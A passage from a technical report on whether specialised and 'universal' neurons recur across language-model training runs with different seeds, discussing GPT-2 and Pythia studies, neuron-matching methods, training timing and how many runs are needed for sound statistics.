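Even if both measurements confirm that a layer learned about chemistry and formed a chemistry neuron, they describe only one training run. A second run with a different seed might repeat the amount of specialisation, its timing, or the roles of individual neurons, and it can repeat any of these without the others. For example, both runs might finish with 40 chemistry neurons, but one might form them by step 1,000 and the other by step 5,000. The 40 neurons in each run might also divide the chemistry texts differently, so that no neuron in one run fires on the same tokens as any neuron in the other.

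The amount of specialisation is the easiest thing to compare across runs, because researchers can apply the same measure to each one. Several results from earlier sections recur when compared this way. The circuit for verb agreement shrank in most of the Pythia runs that Yao and colleagues studied, the Syntactic Sensitivity Index varied across layers in nearly the same way in GPT-2 models trained with different seeds, and the susceptibility maps of Wang and colleagues had a similar layout in four runs. Comparing individual neurons is harder, because researchers first have to decide which neuron in one run corresponds to which in another.

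### Matching neurons between runs

A feed-forward layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron, so swapping neuron 4 with neuron 300, along with their input and output weights, leaves every prediction unchanged. The random starting weights also come from the same distribution for every neuron in a layer, so neuron 4 is no more likely than neuron 300 to become a French detector. The layer number still matters, because each layer works on the output of the layers before it.

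Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, matched neurons by their activations. They ran the same 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models with different seeds, then correlated each neuron in model $a$ with every neuron in the other four. With tens of thousands of candidates, the highest correlation can be fairly large even if the neuron has no real counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also looked for the best match among random mixtures of the neurons in each layer. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the difference between the two, averaged over the set $M$ of other models:

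$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\left(\max_{j}\rho_{i,j}^{a,m}-\max_{j}\bar\rho_{i,j}^{a,m}\right)$$

Here $\rho_{i,j}^{a,m}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{i,j}^{a,m}$ is the correlation with random mixture $j$. The mixtures carry about the same information as the neurons, so a high excess correlation means that the same signal has its own neuron in each run.

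Suppose a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.7 and the best mixture has 0.15. The excess is 0.55, which passes the cut-off of 0.5 that Gurnee and colleagues used. The two neurons still share only about half of their variance (0.7 squared), so they may respond quite differently to some texts. Another neuron might have a match at 0.9 and a mixture at 0.45. It fails despite having a closer match, because much of the layer carries the same signal and the excess is only 0.45.

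Several neurons in one model can have the same best match in another. If model $a$ has three nearly identical comma neurons and model $b$ has one, all three can pass the correlation threshold. The mutual nearest-neighbour rule of Dravid and colleagues would keep only one pair, because each neuron must be the other's best match. But it has no minimum correlation, so some of its matches may be weak. The two methods can give quite different counts for the same models.

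### One to five per cent of neurons

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they acknowledge that they had no principled reason to choose that cut-off. In the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was also about 1.3% in the 160-million-parameter Pythia, but 4.16% in the smaller GPT-2.

For a universal neuron, the highest and lowest of its best correlations in the four other models typically differed by only about 0.1, so a high average rarely comes from one chance match. The closest match also tended to be at a similar depth to the neuron itself.

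Many universal neurons have a clear meaning. The most common kind fires on a single word or part of a word, usually in the first two layers. Others respond to a particular letter, a comma in the previous token, the position in the text, plurals, or places in Canada. Some fire on any text that is not in English. Neurons specialised for the kinds of category in this report can therefore recur across seeds, but Gurnee and colleagues did not test how many do in each category.

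Universal neurons also tend to have unusually long weight vectors, and they are inactive most of the time but occasionally fire very strongly. One would expect this pattern from a neuron that detects one specific feature.

A new training run can reproduce the same arrangement of neuron types across its layers, even though only about one neuron in 80 has a close counterpart in the other runs. Gurnee and colleagues classified neurons by how their output weights affect the next token. Some raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years, and others lower it. In all five of the larger GPT-2 models, neurons of the first type became more common after about the middle layer, and the second type were more common in the last layers.

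### Universal neurons during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the method to checkpoints of five small GPT-2 models from Stanford CRFM. They used 5 million tokens and compared the models at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of 400,000. The share of universal neurons depended far more on the cut-off than on the checkpoint:

| Training step | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
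|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share grew by about a fifth at each cut-off, so the trend does not depend on choosing 0.5. Most of the growth came between the first two checkpoints. Nandan and colleagues describe universal neurons as emerging early and increasing steadily, but these measurements cannot show when they emerged, because at the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training, the share was already 83% of its level at step 300,000. Stanford CRFM's schedule includes about 300 earlier checkpoints for each run, so other researchers could look for when the neurons first appear without training a new model.

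The 4.16% in the earlier study's final model does not show a fall from the 5.71% found three-quarters of the way through training, because the two studies applied the cut-off differently and used different amounts of text. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the excess across four comparison models before applying the cut-off, while Nandan and colleagues applied it to each pair of models separately. A neuron with a close match in one run and poor matches in three others could therefore count for one pair in the second study but fail in the first.

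More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and more than 90% were in the last two layers. If a neuron's status at one checkpoint were unrelated to its status at the next, only about 6% would remain universal. Many neurons could still change status between checkpoints. The share at the 0.5 cut-off works out to about 1,750 of the model's 36,864 neurons at step 100,000 and 2,050 at step 200,000. If exactly 80% persisted, about 350 neurons would stop being universal and 650 would become universal, for a net increase of 300.

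Persistence in this sense also doesn't guarantee that a neuron kept its role. It could have one partner at step 100,000 and a different one at step 200,000, and still count as universal at both. Correlating each neuron's activations at the two checkpoints, on the same text, would show whether its response had changed.

Nandan and colleagues next set all the universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially and raised its loss. Zeroing the non-universal neurons had little effect. The paper describes this control as ablating all the non-universal neurons, and does not report matching the two groups for size. Taken literally, this means they compared about 2,000 universal neurons with 35,000 others, and that GPT-2 could do almost as well without 95% of its feed-forward neurons, which is hard to believe. The control may have been a smaller sample that the paper does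 not describe, in which case readers would need to know its size to interpret the result.

The paper's layer-by-layer tests are also hard to interpret. Removing universal neurons did by far the most damage in the first layer, but removing any large group of neurons there might be as harmful. A fair control would remove the same number of non-universal neurons from the same layer, with weight vectors of similar length. Repeating this with many random selections would show whether universal neurons matter more than others with similarly large weights.

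### What fifty Pythia runs have in common

Researchers can use PolyPythias to study how much neurons specialise, and when, in ten runs of each model size. A new seed changes both the starting weights and the composition of the batches, so a difference between runs could come from either. For the 160-million-parameter model, van der Wal and colleagues also list three runs that change only the data and three that change only the starting weights.

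Researchers can match neurons by number across runs that use new data but the same starting weights, unlike runs whose starting weights differ. Neuron 300, for example, starts as the same unit in each run. If it often ended up with the same role, its starting weights would help explain which neuron specialises for what, whereas the order and grouping of the training text would matter more if it rarely did.

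Van der Wal and colleagues studied the models' internal vectors rather than individual neurons. They trained classifiers to read seven kinds of information from these vectors, including parts of speech, names and sentiment. At every model size, the classifiers began to improve around step 1,000 and came close to their final accuracy by around step 10,000. The results varied little between seeds.

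The runs often gave different answers despite similar accuracy. Cohen's $\kappa$ compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

On two sets of science questions, agreement between runs, measured by $\kappa$, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000. With four options chosen equally often, a $\kappa$ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that agreement was higher early on because the models tended to choose the same wrong answers. The models became more accurate while their answers became less alike, so similar scores are weak evidence that two runs have developed the same specialised neurons.

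Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, whose agreement circuits grew again, were the two clear outliers among the 50 runs. Their final accuracy was unusually low. Statistics of their weights, such as average size and variance, began to differ from those of the other runs long before accuracy fell. But van der Wal and colleagues could not use this as an early warning, because their predictions of final performance became reliable only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

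Van der Wal and colleagues used the same weight statistics to divide training into stages, and the timing of these stages looks less regular in the largest model. The 160-million-parameter runs all left the first stage at around step 2,000. The 410-million-parameter runs left it at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of more than 20,000 steps even without the two outliers.

When the timing matches across seeds, the shared training schedule may be part of the reason. All runs of a given size raise and lower the learning rate at the same steps. The internal vectors, as measured by the classifiers, changed fastest around step 2,000, when the learning rate was near its peak. We therefore cannot learn from new seeds alone whether specialisation would begin at the same step, or after the same amount of text, under another schedule.

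### Regular averages and irregular skills

Attention heads provide evidence both for and against regular timing. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine seeds per size. For each run, Trott averaged each head's attention to the previous token over a collection of stories, then tracked the highest average over training.

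This value began to rise at about the same time in all the runs, between steps 512 and 2,000. A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of its variation across seeds and sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher peaks. The layer containing the strongest head was less consistent, so the rise can happen at a similar time even when that head is in a different layer.

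The spacing of the checkpoints may make the timing look somewhat more uniform than it was. Trott used checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 but none between them, so onsets at steps 520 and 990 would look the same. There was also no checkpoint at step 2,000, and the upper end of the range comes from the fitted curve.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found much less regularity in specific skills. They gave ten runs of each of five Pythia sizes a prompt that repeats a sequence of numbers, and recorded when the correct next number first became the model's top choice. The training step at which this happened varied widely between seeds of the same size. Some of the smaller models never solved the task, but all ten runs solved it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models generally succeeded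 earlier.

Some variation between runs is unavoidable when success means that the correct token ranks first. Suppose the correct token's logit rises by 0.1 relative to that of the next most likely token every 1,000 steps, and one run starts 1 point behind another. The two runs will succeed 10,000 steps apart, even though they improve at the same rate. But in the runs that Baherwani and colleagues examined closely, the correct token's probability jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, so gradual improvement cannot be the whole explanation.

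They traced these jumps to attention. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the checkpoint before it, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the improvement. Previous-token attention is useful for almost any text, but the number task also needs a head that finds the earlier copy of the sequence. A skill that needs several parts can emerge late if any one of those parts is late. This may be why Trott found regular timing for one simple component while Baherwani and colleagues found irregular timing for whole skills.

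Neither study measured neurons, but if neurons behave similarly, the average selectivity of a layer should rise at a more predictable time than the selectivity of any one specialised neuron. A claim that a particular neuron becomes specialised at step 5,000 needs to be checked with repeat runs, even if the layer as a whole is known to change at a consistent time across runs.

### Predictions that converge, then diverge

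Fehlauer and colleagues compared the full output of five PolyPythias runs for each model size. For two runs that assign probabilities $p(s)$ and $p'(s)$ to each possible next token $s$, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

The KL divergence of one run's next-token prediction from another's is zero when the two predictions are identical. If the first run gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the second gives both 0.5, the divergence is 0.37 nats. The measure compares the runs only with each other, so two models that make the same bad predictions also score zero.

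Averaged over 4,662 tokens of text, the divergence went through four phases:

| Training steps | Differences between runs | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Very little, and every token is about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Fall sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rise sharply | How to use the preceding text |
| After 2,000 | Fall slowly in larger models | How to continue repeated sequences, among other things |

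In the smallest models, the differences between runs hardly fell in the last phase and ended about as large as they were at the start. Nouns, verbs and adjectives differed more between runs than function words such as determiners and pronouns.

Several kinds of specialisation appear while the runs' predictions diverge. In the Pythia run that Quirke and colleagues studied, German neurons became numerous around step 512, and Yao and colleagues found that models learned verb agreement between steps 512 and 2,000. Every run could develop such neurons then and still use them differently. Matching neurons across runs at each checkpoint would show whether their activations also diverge.

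Fehlauer and colleagues' results show where to look for differences between runs, but not whether specialised neurons recur. Two models can make similar predictions with different neurons, because rearranging or splitting a layer's neurons can leave its output unchanged. If their predictions differ, something inside the models differs too, but it could be in the attention layers or in how the models combine the same neurons.

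In one of the five runs at 410 million parameters, seed 3, the loss spiked around step 83,000. This run is in four of the ten possible pairs, so it could strongly affect the late part of that curve. Repeating the calculation without seed 3 would show how much.

### More recurring neurons in larger models, but a smaller share

Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons were rarer in the larger of two GPT-2 models, but model size may not be the only factor. The 160-million-parameter Pythia is close in size to the smaller GPT-2 but had only about a third of its share of universal neurons. Dravid and colleagues studied a much wider range of sizes, from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They paired models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia and OPT, and used about 10 million tokens for each pair.

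The number of mutual matches rose with the average number of neurons $x$ as

$$|\mathcal R|=c\,x^{\alpha}$$

with an exponent $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. With $\alpha=0.6$, a model with ten times as many neurons has four times as many matches, so the share falls by 60%. Over the full range, from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, the number of matches would grow tenfold and their share would fall to about a fifth. Networks with random weights produced few matches and no such trend.

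Duplicate neurons could explain some of the fall in this share. If a larger model has several near-copies of a neuron, the mutual rule may match only one of them. Counting groups of similar neurons instead of single neurons would test this.

The matched neurons were also more selective on average in larger models, while the average selectivity of the other neurons fell slightly and stayed close to zero. Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity by comparing each neuron's output weights with the direction of every token in the vocabulary, to see whether the neuron had an unusually strong effect on just a few tokens. In larger Pythia models, more of the passages that activated the matched neurons most strongly came from code and mathematics, although every Pythia model had the same training text.

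When a smaller share of neurons have matches, the average selectivity of the matched neurons can rise for that reason alone, because selective neurons are easier to match. If selectivity followed the same bell curve in every model and only the most selective neurons had matches, the top 10% would average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean and the top 2% would average 2.4. But the unmatched neurons would also become more selective on average, because they would include neurons selective enough to have had matches in smaller models. Dravid and colleagues found that unmatched neurons become less selective, which suggests that the gap in selectivity between the two groups does widen in larger models.

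This trend comes from comparing finished models of different sizes, and a small finished model is not equivalent to an early checkpoint of a large one. The same trend could appear if neurons in a single run became more selective at any point in training, or if they lost selectivity after an early peak. Dravid and colleagues leave the question of how recurring neurons emerge during training to future work. Applying their matching rule to the PolyPythias checkpoints would extend the comparison to training. Those runs share an architecture and text collection, so this would also remove many other differences between the models.

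### What a missing match means

The 95% or more of neurons without a universal match may still include specialised ones. If neuron 300 fires on new French texts of many kinds, and removing it damages predictions only for French, then this model has a French neuron and depends on it, even if no other run produces one. A second run tests whether training usually produces such a neuron.

Matching can also fail when the specialisation itself recurs. Suppose that 10% of the tokens are French and a neuron in the first run has an activation of 1 on all of them and 0 elsewhere. The second run uses several neurons, each of which fires on an equal part of the French tokens and on nothing else:

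| Neurons that divide up French in the second run | Correlation of each with the French neuron in the first run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.48 |

With four neurons, no single correlation reaches 0.5, even though the sum of their activations matches the original neuron perfectly. Researchers looking for universal neurons would therefore find no counterpart, even though all four would prove highly selective for French if tested for it. For this reason, it is useful to search labelled text for neurons with the same role as well as matching neurons by correlation. It is also useful to predict the original neuron's activation from a small group of neurons in the other run, provided the researcher checks the prediction on fresh text.

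Polysemantic neurons also make it harder to match neurons across runs. One run might produce a neuron that responds to French and chemistry, while another produces one that responds to French and legal text. Both neurons would activate on French but differ on chemistry and legal text, so their correlation could be low. A neuron may therefore lack a match only because the two runs combined the same features differently.

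A match between runs is strong evidence that a response did not arise by chance in one run, especially if the match survives the shuffled-input control. The label could still be wrong, because researchers can mistake a recipe neuron for a French neuron in every run. New seeds also don't correct the selection effects described earlier if researchers choose the best neurons in each run and score them on the same text they used to choose them.

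### How many runs are enough

Suppose that the number of French neurons rises between two checkpoints in each of five runs. If rises and falls were equally likely, the probability that all $R$ runs would change in the same direction is

$$p=2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^R$$

If every run changes in the same direction, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625 for five runs and 0.031 for six, so five runs cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test gives 0.031 for five runs, but it is valid only if the researchers predicted the direction before looking at the results. The GPT-2 suite has five runs of each size and PolyPythias has ten. With ten runs, the two-sided p-value is 0.021 if nine change in the same direction and 0.11 if eight do.

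The sign test ignores the size of each change. A $t$-test uses it and can give a much smaller p-value for five similar rises, but it requires the changes to be roughly normally distributed across runs. Five runs are too few to check that, and loss spikes like those in PolyPythias make it doubtful. There is little practical difference between p-values of 0.06 and 0.03, and reporting the result for every run is more informative.

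Larger samples of text cannot make up for too few runs. If each of $R$ runs is measured on its own $n$ documents, the variance of the average result is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{text}}^2}{Rn}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\sigma_{\text{text}}$ is the standard deviation between documents. Let these be 4 and 20 percentage points for some measure of specialisation. One run with 100 documents gives a standard error of 4.5 points. Using a million documents only reduces it to 4.0, while five runs with 100 documents each reduce it to 2.0.

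Measuring more neurons in one run is no substitute for repeating the run, because all the neurons share its starting weights, data order and any loss spikes. A p-value based on 10,000 neurons from one model can show that the neurons in that model changed, but not that those in another run would change in the same way. Comparisons between pairs of runs are not independent either. Five runs give ten pairs, but each run appears in four of them, so one unusual run can affect 40% of the comparisons.

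Detecting uncommon outcomes requires even more runs. Five runs chosen at random from the ten of the 410-million-parameter Pythia would miss both outliers 22% of the time. All ten runs solved the number task used by Baherwani and colleagues, but even if each run had a 26% chance of failing, all ten would still succeed 5% of the time.
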